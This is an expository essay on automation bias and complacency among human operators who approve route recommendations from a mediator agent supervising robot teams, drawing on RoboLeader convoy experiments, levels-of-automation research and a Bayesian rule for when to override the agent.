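# Automation bias and complacency when an agent recommends actions to the supervisor of a robot team

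## How one person supervises a robot team through an agent

Automation bias is using a machine's advice as a substitute for finding and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency, in research on automation, means checking a machine less than the situation calls for. Both terms come from aviation, but the same problems occur wherever a person has to approve what a computer proposes, including in the control of robot teams. An operator, who supervises the robots and has the final say, can look after several of them if a software agent collects their reports, plans for them and recommends what to do next. When the agent is wrong, operators often accept recommendations that they should have rejected.

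Researchers have offered several explanations. The operator may be too removed from controlling the robots to follow what is happening, may lack the information to overrule the agent, or may have too little attention left to check its recommendations. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct.

### Supervisory control and its two loops

Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for machines, watches them and steps in when needed, while the machines handle moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea. Sheridan (2016) recounts in *Human–Robot Interaction* that early remote manipulators handled nuclear waste under continuous human control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered how much of that control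 a computer could take over when the manipulator is on an undersea vehicle.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the operator sets a computer's starting conditions, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop through sensors, motors and the surroundings. In that loop, the computer measures the result of each action and uses it to correct the next. In the looser sense, the computer only has to condense raw data into a display or turn a general command into detailed steps. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of control is in use, because everything passes through the computer either way.

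The name is based on an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Supervising a machine can be very simple. Someone who sees a passenger hurrying towards an elevator and presses the "door open" button has supervised an automatic process and intervened in it.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes supervisory control as two loops. In the inner loop, the robot repeatedly reads its sensors and acts on the world. In the outer loop, the operator sees the robot's status on a display, works out what it means, and sends back a new goal or a correction. The loops are separate, but trouble in one tends to cause trouble in the other. The operator's work in the outer loop is mostly mental and comes in bursts. Sheridan and Hennessy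 divide it into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the episode.

### Why attention runs out

An operator with a single robot can close the outer loop at any moment, but an operator with several has to neglect the others while attending to one. In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings, participants sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects and had eight minutes to get the objects and the robots out again. They could direct only one robot at a time, and every pick-up needed their help with a visual task, so a robot that had reached its object stood idle until the participant came back to it.

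Two quantities set a rough ceiling on the size of the team. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to grasp a robot's situation, decide what it should do and enter the command. Neglect time is how long the robot can then carry on alone before its performance drops below some acceptable level. Suppose interaction takes ten seconds and neglect time is forty. In those forty seconds the operator can serve four other robots, which makes five in all. In general:

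maximum team size = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can effectively control. The formula for fan-out overestimates it because it assumes that each robot gets attention the moment it needs it. In practice, robots wait while the operator deals with another robot or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that any forecast of how many aircraft one person can handle has to model the sources of these waits, since the waits could make the system fail. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) point out in *Humans and Autonomy* that interaction and neglect times help only if someone can predict when each robot will need attention, which is often impossible in combat.

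A 2009 review by Huadong Wang and colleagues put the plateau at four to nine or more robots, depending on how autonomous the robots were and how demanding the surroundings. More autonomous robots have longer neglect times, so this range reflects the robots available at the time. In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), people searched for targets with four robots and with eight, both within that range. With eight, they found significantly fewer targets and reported a significantly higher workload.

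### What a mediator agent takes over

One solution is to give the operator a single point of contact, called a mediator agent. This software gathers the robots' reports, plans for the robots and recommends actions to the operator. In an early version of this idea, Sheridan and Hennessy described an intelligent computer, comparable to a knowledgeable member of staff, as the key feature of supervisory control. They noted that one such computer could serve many lower-level control systems at once.

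The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida built RoboLeader, a mediator agent, to study how people work with such agents. The 2010 version mainly planned routes, and it handled three kinds of event. When a hostile or blocked area appeared on the map, RoboLeader identified the planned routes that crossed it. For each affected robot, it picked a point on each side of the area, computed a path between them along the area's edge, and inserted that path into the old route, keeping as much of the original route as possible. When a place suddenly became a high priority, it chose which robots to divert and planned each one's path there and then on to its original destination. When a robot broke down, it planned a route for a recovery team.

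The operator could then approve or change the finished route around a blocked area. Barnes and colleagues describe the agent as an intermediate supervisor that remains subordinate to the human supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander.

In that first study, people who worked with RoboLeader finished their missions about 13 percent faster than people who worked without it, but they did not find more targets. Adding an agent also has a drawback that mission times do not measure. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that activity on one level of a layered system is largely hidden from the other levels. This is efficient in normal operation, but when something goes wrong, the supervisor may find it very hard to work out what state the system is in.

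### One decision on the convoy's route

Later RoboLeader studies moved from searching for targets to escorting a convoy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which the participant acted as operator for three simulated vehicles: a manned ground vehicle that the participant notionally rode in, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. The convoy followed a planned route through a city. The screen showed a map, a text window for RoboLeader, another for messages from command, and camera feeds from the vehicles.

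Suppose an icon for dense fog appears on the map, on the road ahead of the convoy. Messages arrive about every thirty seconds. Some messages from command concern other units, and the operator should ignore them. Others report whether there really is a danger on the convoy's route, and one of these may state that the fog has cleared. As the convoy nears the spot, RoboLeader recommends a detour, shown on the map as a dashed line. The operator has fifteen seconds to click a button acknowledging RoboLeader's message. If the operator does nothing, the convoy stays on its original road. After the click, the simulation pauses until the operator accepts or rejects the detour.

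The icon and the messages from command determine the right answer. The operator should accept the agent's recommendation if the fog is still there and reject it if command has reported that the fog has cleared. The camera feeds matter little to this choice because they are for a separate task, in which the operator watches for armed people near the convoy and clicks on each one. Command also asks eighteen questions per mission to test what the operator has noticed and understood. The final choice has no deadline, but the evidence for it arrived earlier, among other messages, while the operator was busy with something else.

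Depending on the group, RoboLeader gave participants only a recommendation, a recommendation with a reason, or a recommendation with a reason and the age of the information. The two experiments differed in what the map showed. In the first, all participants were told beforehand that the detour was at least as safe as the original road, but they knew nothing else about it. In the second, icons marked possible hazards on both routes.

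Participants each completed three missions with six recommendations per mission, four right and two wrong. Each person therefore made eighteen decisions, and each decision had one of four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right (12 of 18) | Right acceptance | Wrong rejection |
| Recommendation is wrong (6 of 18) | Wrong acceptance | Right rejection |

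Wrongly rejecting the agent's recommendation sends the convoy into a hazard, which is worse than the needless detour caused by wrongly accepting one. In the first experiment, participants also had reason to think the detour was harmless. An operator in doubt could therefore sensibly lean towards accepting.

Describing an operator also requires counting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Someone who accepts everything without reading a word scores 12 out of 18, which looks respectable, with six wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections. Two operators who each wrongly accept three of the six bad recommendations can also differ in how they treat the twelve good ones. An operator who accepts all twelve can tell good from bad to some extent, while one who accepts only six is accepting half of each kind, no better than tossing a coin. Psychologists distinguish discrimination, which is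 how well an operator tells good recommendations from bad ones, from acceptance tendency, which is how ready the operator is to accept any recommendation. A count of wrong acceptances mixes the two. Wright and colleagues count wrong rejections separately and read them as a sign of distrust or of poor situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next.

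### Where the agent stands on the scale of automation

How much of a decision a machine takes over is its level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for it in 1978. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and Wright and colleagues use that version:

1. The system offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The system offers a complete set of options.
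3. The system narrows the options to a few.
4. The system suggests one option.
5. The system executes its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The system gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The system acts, then informs the person.
8. The system acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The system acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The system decides everything and ignores the person.

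Wright and colleagues place their convoy task at step 5. It belongs there because the convoy takes no detour if the operator never responds, whereas at step 6 silence would count as consent. Barnes and colleagues mention a missile defense arrangement that works like step 6. An operator can override the automatic response until a critical moment, after which the defenses fire on their own.

At step 5, the operator has full authority but very little to do. The agent has noticed the hazard, found a way around it and prepared the commands, so the operator only has to click. Each step up the scale moves the operator further from the inner loop, and many researchers suspect that this distance causes problems. They describe the resulting state as "out of the loop", meaning that the operator no longer follows the situation well enough to judge it or take over.

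### Automation bias and complacency

Complacency is the older of the two terms. By the 1970s, analysts of aviation incident reports were using it to describe crews who assumed that all was well and stopped watching their instruments. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh brought it into the laboratory in 1993, with experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They also devised a questionnaire on attitudes to automation, meant to measure how prone a person is to complacency. Wright and colleagues gave their participants an updated version. On this view, complacent behavior requires both a disposition in the person and conditions that encourage it, such as inexperience, a heavy workload and a consistently reliable machine.

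In the mid-1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for people's tendency to let an automated aid replace their own search for information. They too began with aviation, testing professional pilots in a simulated cockpit, and then ran similar tests with students in the laboratory.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, but each can occur without the other. Complacency can occur without any advice, as when a pilot stops checking an autopilot that recommends nothing. Automation bias requires advice, because the advice replaces the person's own judgment, and it can affect even someone who has looked at the evidence. In the convoy, an operator who trusts RoboLeader and stops reading command's messages is complacent. An operator who reads that the fog has cleared but still takes a detour because RoboLeader recommends it shows automation bias.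 An operator who skips the messages because a recommendation is sure to come shows both.

Wright and colleagues treat automation bias as complacency in decision-making, and score it from zero to six by counting the wrong recommendations an operator accepted. The score is easy to collect because the computer logs every click, but it is an uncertain guide to how much an operator checked. It misses every case in which an operator accepted a good recommendation without looking, and two thirds of the recommendations were good. It can also count operators who read command's message but misunderstood it, forgot it, or judged the detour safer.

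Wright and colleagues also timed the decisions to help separate complacency from plain error, reasoning that a quick answer suggests little deliberation. But an operator can equally answer quickly because they had worked out what to do before the recommendation appeared.

Earlier RoboLeader studies had shown that the agent reduced the operator's workload without always improving performance or situation awareness, and that operators often accepted its recommendations. Wright and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Operators might have lost track of the situation and so had no independent view to compare with the agent's. Or they might have followed it well enough to realize that they knew too little to overrule the agent confidently, and so deliberately chose to accept. This second kind of operator also produces wrong acceptances and is at the center of the dispute, but both kinds appear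 in the log as the same click.

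## The view that distance from control causes complacency

One explanation for why operators accept bad recommendations is that they have lost track of the situation because the agent now does the work that used to keep them informed. Wright and colleagues write that a mediator agent frees the operator for other tasks but also creates "the distance that makes effective supervision of the team more difficult". The case for this explanation comes from research on control rooms and cockpits that predates RoboLeader by decades.

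### Bainbridge on operators who only monitor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the argument its best-known form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers often automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that people can do these tasks well only with knowledge that comes from running the process themselves.

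Some of this knowledge concerns the present state of the plant. Operators in control keep in mind conclusions about what the process will do next and what they will have to do about it, rather than raw readings. These conclusions take time to form. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks this understanding, and has to act on very little information if something needs doing quickly.

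Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot the target in both directions. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the automatic system fails. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have.

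Bainbridge's point about checking a computer's decisions bears most directly on mediator agents. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot verify each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers used a computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

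Bainbridge also considered computers that only advise. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking about the process. In a study by A. R. Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. An operator who avoids complacency by checking the agent's advice may therefore lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

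### From a finished plan to a wrong acceptance

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a "passive information processor", who watches what a computer does and accepts or rejects it. RoboLeader's operator does something close to this with a recommended route. Kaber and Endsley write that operators who are out of the loop miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the situation and lose manual skill.

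In a robot team, the process would start when a mediator agent takes over most of the planning and instructing, two of the five parts of supervision that Sheridan and Hennessy listed. The operator still monitors and intervenes, but has fewer episodes to learn from. People who route four robots by hand have to look up where each one is, what lies ahead of it and which roads are open, so they learn the state of the team without setting out to. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice odd behavior in the variables they check to control a process, but may be poor at noticing it in others. When an agent reads the robots' reports and does the routing, the operator no longer has to check any of these variables for control.

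The operator's situation awareness then declines. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition of the term most researchers use, divides it into perceiving (Level 1), understanding (Level 2) and anticipating (Level 3). Each level builds on the one before, and all take time to develop. An operator who passively receives a finished plan may reach Level 1, but reaching Level 2 requires connecting the facts. Bainbridge cites memory research showing that people remember information better the more they have processed its meaning, and wonders how much operators learn from a display so good that they never have to think about it.

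When a recommendation arrives, the operator can check it or accept it, and checking takes much more effort. The operator has to recall what the map showed, what command reported and which road each report concerned, and then work out what follows. Accepting takes one click, and it usually turns out well because the agent is usually right. But each recommendation accepted without checking is one more decision the operator has not thought through, which leaves them less prepared for the next.

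Airline crews have lost track in this way. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. They also describe the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for takeoff and relied on an automatic warning that never came. According to HindSight (2024), an aviation safety magazine, airline dispatchers on the ground are also out of the loop when a computer gives them a flight plan without showing how it produced the plan.

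Accident reports like these cannot show whether distance was the cause. Crews also miss things when they fly by hand, and investigators rarely have a comparable flight without the automation, so finding out requires an experiment.

### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment that both Wright and colleagues and Kaber and Endsley cite. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The experiment compared five levels of control, from participants deciding everything themselves to the system deciding everything. At the three levels in between, the system gave advice, acted if the participant consented, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. Acting with consent is step 5 on the scale of automation, where Wright and colleagues place RoboLeader. The expert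 system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions alone.

Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness was lower most likely because participants had switched from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. They also considered that participants might have stopped watching closely, or that the automation might have changed the feedback participants received.

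Wright and colleagues report that an intermediate level of automation raised Level 1 awareness but not Level 2, so participants perceived more of the situation without understanding it better. In the convoy, an operator in that state would know about the fog icon and command's message about it, but would not realize that the message made the detour unnecessary.

The experiment supports the early steps of the mechanism better than the last one. Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people decided after the expert system stopped working, when it was obvious that they had to take over. A wrong recommendation from RoboLeader, by contrast, looks exactly like a right one. Slow decisions after a breakdown show that people were unprepared, but not that they would have accepted bad advice while the system was running.

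Kaber and Endsley treat complacency both as a result of being out of the loop and as a reason operators lose awareness. Both can be true, since an operator who trusts the agent too much stops monitoring the robots and then loses track of them. Finding that the same operators have poor awareness and accept wrong recommendations therefore does not show that distance from control caused either problem. To test that, researchers have to change the operator's role and see whether acceptance of wrong recommendations changes too.

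### When more distance improved understanding

Kaber and Endsley changed the role in finer steps by dividing a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigning each part to the person, the computer or both. This gave ten levels of automation, a different set from Sheridan and Verplank's. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explains that such intermediate levels might keep the operator involved, whereas researchers had traditionally assigned a task either to the person or to the machine.

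Thirty university students used the ten levels in a simulation. Boxes of different sizes and colors moved at different speeds towards the center of a screen. Participants were rewarded for eliminating boxes before they reached the center and penalized for those that arrived. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to choose which ones to eliminate. Each participant did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, leaving the participant in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times so the researchers could ask what the participant had perceived, understood and expected.

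As the distance view predicts, participants recovered better from the failures if they had been carrying out the actions themselves, one target at a time, than if they had been lining up targets in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning ahead had drawn participants' attention away from the present.

The results for the awareness questions were very different. The levels differed only in how well participants understood the situation, and participants understood it better when they did not have to select the option alone. Five of the ten levels showed this pattern.

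| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who carries it out | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Worse |
| Batch Processing | Person | Person | Computer | Worse |
| Rigid System | Computer | Person | Computer | Worse |
| Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Better |
| Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better |

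Of these levels, Blended Decision Making is closest to RoboLeader's arrangement, in which the agent picks a route and the operator approves it. Participants understood the situation better at that level than when they did everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute the difference to selecting options, which took time participants could otherwise have spent looking at the targets.

This result is a serious problem for any simple claim that distance reduces awareness, because it shows that an operator can be further from control and understand more, at least when the agent saves enough work. However, the task favored the distant operator. Everything relevant was on one screen and changed in plain view, and the trials were too short for skill to fade. An operator who must remember a text message about fog until a recommendation arrives has a harder job.

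### Four things that "distance" can mean

"Distance" covers lost awareness, lost skill, passivity and a weaker sense of responsibility, and an operator can have any one without the others. Participants in the convoy experiments learned the task the day they were tested, so they had no long-practiced skill to lose, but they could still lose track of events. A veteran route planner might follow events perfectly but still approve whatever the agent proposes, assuming that checking is now the agent's job. Bainbridge likens operators who do not know which tasks the computer is handling, or how, to human teams without clearly assigned responsibilities.

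Lost awareness and passivity would leave different patterns in an operator's decisions. Lost awareness makes an operator worse at telling good recommendations from bad, but does not by itself make them more likely to accept. An operator who had lost track completely and guessed at random would accept half of the bad recommendations and reject half of the good ones. To explain why operators mostly err by accepting, the distance view also needs passivity, trust or a sense that the agent is responsible. Any of these makes operators more likely to accept recommendations, and could do so even when they know exactly what is going on.

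Distance from control does not always make people passive. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. In a study by H. W. Sinaiko, people let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the weather or other outside conditions were abnormal, but planned more when something went wrong with the aircraft. The researchers thought the autopilot had freed the pilots to think.

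In partial reply, Endsley's work suggests that the different parts of the problem share a cause, the role given to the operator, and that a designer can change that role. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, accordingly treat the out-of-the-loop problem as one of several effects of automation on awareness, alongside poor understanding of the automation and changes in workload and displays. Kaber and Endsley want to divide the work so that both the person and the computer stay involved, rather than have the person do everything.

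That is sensible advice for designers, but accepting it means giving up the idea that distance is a single quantity that makes operators steadily worse as it grows. The remedy also depends on which part is at fault. Operators who have lost skill need practice, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator. Practice would do little for a skilled operator who thinks checking is somebody else's responsibility.

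### What the distance view predicts

If distance causes complacency, wrong acceptances should become more common as the agent gains authority. An operator who chooses among several routes has to compare them, one who approves a single route can skip the comparison, and one who can only veto a route can let it go ahead without doing anything. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Since autonomy and reliability often increase together, experiments that vary the agent's autonomy have to hold its error rate constant. Otherwise, operators may check less because there are fewer errors to find.

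If this view is right, operators should also keep accepting wrong recommendations when the facts needed to reject them are on the screen, because an operator who has stopped forming an independent picture of the situation will not start just because the facts are displayed. If showing the facts were enough to stop these mistakes, a lack of information would explain them better. The convoy task makes this a demanding test because its operators have no deadline for the final choice, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators were short of time. Distance can therefore explain the convoy operators' mistakes only if they missed the meaning of earlier messages or did not bother to reconstruct it.

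Finally, operators should accept fewer wrong recommendations when they take part in the decision, for example by choosing a route before seeing the agent's. Wright and colleagues propose a milder measure, agent transparency, which they hope will bring the operator back into the loop. But reading the agent's reasons is less active than planning a route, so if transparency failed, that would not refute the distance view. Taking part also requires effort. In Kaber and Endsley's simulation, people who had to select options themselves understood the situation less well, so a busy operator given more of the work might check the agent's recommendations even less.

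## The view that operators lack the information to override

An operator can follow events closely and still have good reason to accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. If the agent is usually right and the operator cannot tell when it is mistaken, the operator does best to follow it. On this view, many wrong acceptances result from a sensible policy, and the fault lies in the information the operator had.

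The case is strongest where the agent takes more into account than a person can. Irandoust and Benaskeur, in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, describe a system that advises a warship's crew on which threats to engage first. Suppose two missiles are approaching and the system recommends engaging the less dangerous one first, because it would otherwise enter a blind zone of the radar that guides the ship's own missiles while the ship dealt with the more dangerous one. The recommended order lets the ship engage both, but it looks like a mistake because navies commonly set the order by how threatening each target is. Irandoust and Benaskeur note that people can keep only a few constraints in mind at a time, so they often work on a simplified version of the problem. An operator who disagrees with the system may have left out a constraint that the system considered.

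### Facts, reasons and track record

Operators can lack any of three kinds of information: facts about the world, the agent's reasons, and the agent's record of reliability. In the first convoy experiment, participants knew almost nothing about the detour, so they could not weigh its risks against those of the planned road. More reports, sensors or map icons can supply missing facts. An explanation from the agent would help only if the agent had the facts itself.

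The agent's reasons matter most when the operator has information that the agent lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows from intelligence reports to be unimportant. Unless the agent gives its reasons, the operator may not realize that this constraint has made the plan worse. In the convoy, an operator who has read that the fog has cleared can dismiss a detour if RoboLeader gives fog as the reason for it. If RoboLeader gives no reason, the operator cannot tell whether it has found some other danger on the road.

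An operator who cannot check a recommendation can use the agent's record of reliability to decide how much weight to give it. An overall average can mislead, because an agent may do well in one setting and badly in another. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that used colors to show how reliable each piece of information behind an automated aid was. Green meant fully reliable, yellow partly reliable and red poor, and older information counted as less reliable. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people who saw the colors than among people who used the aid without them.

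None of these remedies can fully replace the others. A good track record does not show which recommendation is wrong, and a reason such as "dense fog" is of little use to an operator who doesn't know whether the fog has cleared.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Probability theory gives a rule for when to override. Let *r* be the agent's reliability, meaning the share of its recommendations that are right. Before the operator looks at any evidence, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are (1 − *r*) to *r*. The strength of the evidence against it is a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the recommendation is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the recommendation is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the two:

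odds that the recommendation is wrong = likelihood ratio × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The operator also has to consider the cost of each mistake, meaning how much worse it is than the right choice. Accepting does harm only if the recommendation is wrong, and rejecting does harm only if it is right. Rejecting is therefore better when

probability wrong × cost of a wrong acceptance > probability right × cost of a wrong rejection

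Dividing both sides by the probability that the recommendation is right, and by the cost of a wrong acceptance, leaves the odds on one side and a ratio of costs on the other. Substituting the first formula for the odds gives the override rule:

reject only if likelihood ratio > [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × [cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance]

RoboLeader was right two thirds of the time in the convoy experiments. If wrongly rejecting a recommendation does as much harm as wrongly accepting one, overriding RoboLeader is justified only if the operator has evidence that is more than twice as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. For an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely. If a wrong rejection does more harm than a wrong acceptance, as when it sends the convoy into a hazard, these thresholds rise in proportion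 to the ratio of the two harms.

| Agent's reliability | Threshold if both mistakes cost the same | Threshold if a wrong rejection costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 297 |

The threshold rises steeply near the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight as a probability but is a fivefold increase in the odds. They suggest showing uncertainty as a range or a graphic, because people find numerical probabilities confusing. They also suggest training operators to interpret extreme values.

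Whether a message from command justifies overriding the agent depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose command's reports about fog are right nine times in ten, whether or not there is fog. A report that the fog has cleared is then nine times as likely if it has cleared as if it hasn't (a likelihood ratio of 9). Suppose also that an unnecessary detour is as bad as skipping a necessary one. If the agent is right two thirds of the time, the report raises the probability that its detour is unnecessary to about 82 percent, so the operator should reject the detour. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time, that probability is only about 32 percent, and the operator should accept it.

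This calculation assumes that the agent has not already used the message. If RoboLeader had read it and still recommended the detour, the message would be much weaker evidence of a mistake. An operator who does not know what information the agent used therefore cannot tell how much weight to give their own evidence.

An operator with no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is below the threshold whenever the agent is right more than half the time and both mistakes are equally bad. This operator should accept every recommendation, which gives 12 right decisions out of 18 in the convoy. If the operator instead rejected a third of the recommendations at random to allow for the agent's mistakes, they would on average wrongly accept four of the six bad ones and wrongly reject four of the twelve good ones, leaving 10 right decisions.

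An uninformed operator should reject every recommendation if a wrong acceptance does sufficiently more harm than a wrong rejection. When the agent is right two thirds of the time, a wrong acceptance would have to do more than twice as much harm. When the agent is right 95 percent of the time, it would have to do more than 19 times as much. In the convoy example, a wrong rejection does more harm than a wrong acceptance, which strengthens the case for deferring to the agent.

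### Transparency as a design program

If operators defer because they lack information, designers should put that information on the display. Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model as a guide to what an operator needs to see. They define agent transparency as how well an interface helps the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

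The model has three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. RoboLeader's dashed line on the map is Level 1 information. Level 2 covers why the agent proposes those actions, including its constraints and the trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast. It also includes the agent's limitations, such as how often it makes mistakes.

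Chen and colleagues give as an example a Level 2 display suggested by Kilgore and Voshell, in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could reach a target, and the icon's opacity shows how well equipped the vehicle is for the task. An operator could see at a glance why the agent had passed over the closest vehicle. Without the opacity cue, the agent's choice of a more distant vehicle would look like a mistake.

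The SAT levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but a display can provide one SAT level without the others. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, also traces the model to a framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and to research on trust by Lee and See, who argued that people need to understand a machine's purpose, how it works and how well it performs.

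Bhaskara also describes an earlier model by Lyons, which partly overlaps but adds information about the operator. In Lyons's model, a robot should explain how it reaches its decisions and also show what it has detected about the operator's state, such as fatigue. In one of Lyons's examples, a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows how the robot does this, and learns that someone has tampered with the sensors, has reason to distrust the robot's output and take over.

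The SAT model deals mainly with what the operator needs to know about the agent. Level 2 supplies the agent's reasons and Level 3 most of its record. The operator learns about the world mainly through what the agent has detected or taken into account. If the agent has no information about the detour, even a perfectly transparent display cannot show whether it is safe.

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept good recommendations and override bad ones, not to trust the agent more, and they expect transparency to lower trust in an unreliable agent. They also list an outcome in which the operator rightly rejects a recommendation but replaces it with another wrong one, which cannot happen with the convoy's yes-or-no choice. An operator who has to devise an alternative therefore needs more information than one who only has to spot a mistake.

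Transparency also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it gives operators more to read, which should increase their workload. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, warn that it can make people more inclined to agree with advice, even though it also makes their use of automation more accurate. A persuasive reason can make operators more likely to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones.

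### The claim that operators refuse unexplained advice

In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) attribute to Paradis and colleagues (2005) the view that operators will not accept advice without knowing the reasons for it. If that were true, withholding reasons would cause operators to reject correct advice instead of accepting incorrect advice. Wright, Chen and colleagues dispute this view on the basis of the first convoy experiment.

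Benaskeur, one of Paradis's co-authors, makes a milder version of the claim with Irandoust. They write that naval operators may discard a recommendation if they do not fully understand it or if it differs from the solution they had in mind. These operators work under great stress and know that others will hold them responsible for the decision.

Irandoust and Benaskeur therefore propose a system that prepares answers to the operator's likely objections. While working out its recommendation, the system stores the constraints that other plans would violate. It first presents the arguments that best answer the likely objections, then responds to any other objections the operator raises. Some constraints, such as the rules of engagement or a lack of ammunition, are fixed, but others can change, for example if the ship moves or the crew repairs a damaged weapon. Irandoust and Benaskeur expect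 operators to challenge arguments based on the changeable constraints, because operators may be able to remove them.

The override rule is consistent with both kinds of behavior. A naval officer who has already worked out a different plan has some evidence against the system's plan, and may reasonably regard a wrong acceptance as disastrous. The convoy operator has no competing plan beyond staying on the road, and in the first experiment had been told that the detour was at least as safe. Under the rule, the officer should therefore be cautious about accepting the recommendation, and the convoy operator about rejecting it. An operator who expects more blame for one mistake than for the other may also weigh the two mistakes differently than the commander does.

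### Predictions about both kinds of mistake

Unlike the distance view, the information view predicts that operators will accept fewer wrong recommendations when they receive the facts they were missing, even if the agent keeps the same authority. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) uses the two convoy experiments to test whether more information has this effect.

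Wrong rejections also matter to this test. The second experiment's hazard icons give operators facts about the detour, but they can also make a needless detour seem worse, so operators might reject more good recommendations along with the bad ones. The information view gets its clearest support if wrong acceptances fall and wrong rejections do not rise, because that would show that operators are better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, not just less inclined to accept any.

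If operators learn from the agent's record that it is less reliable than they thought, they should need less evidence to reject a recommendation, so they should reject more recommendations, both good and bad. The record alone does not help them tell which ones are bad. The agent's reasons should help most when operators know something the agent has missed, and should add little when the facts already make the right answer clear.

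If this view is correct, operators who defer because they know they lack information should have little confidence in their own judgment about the route and should look at further evidence when it is easy to get. A lack of information cannot explain why operators accept a recommendation when they have conclusive evidence against it, understand that evidence and know that the agent has not taken it into account.

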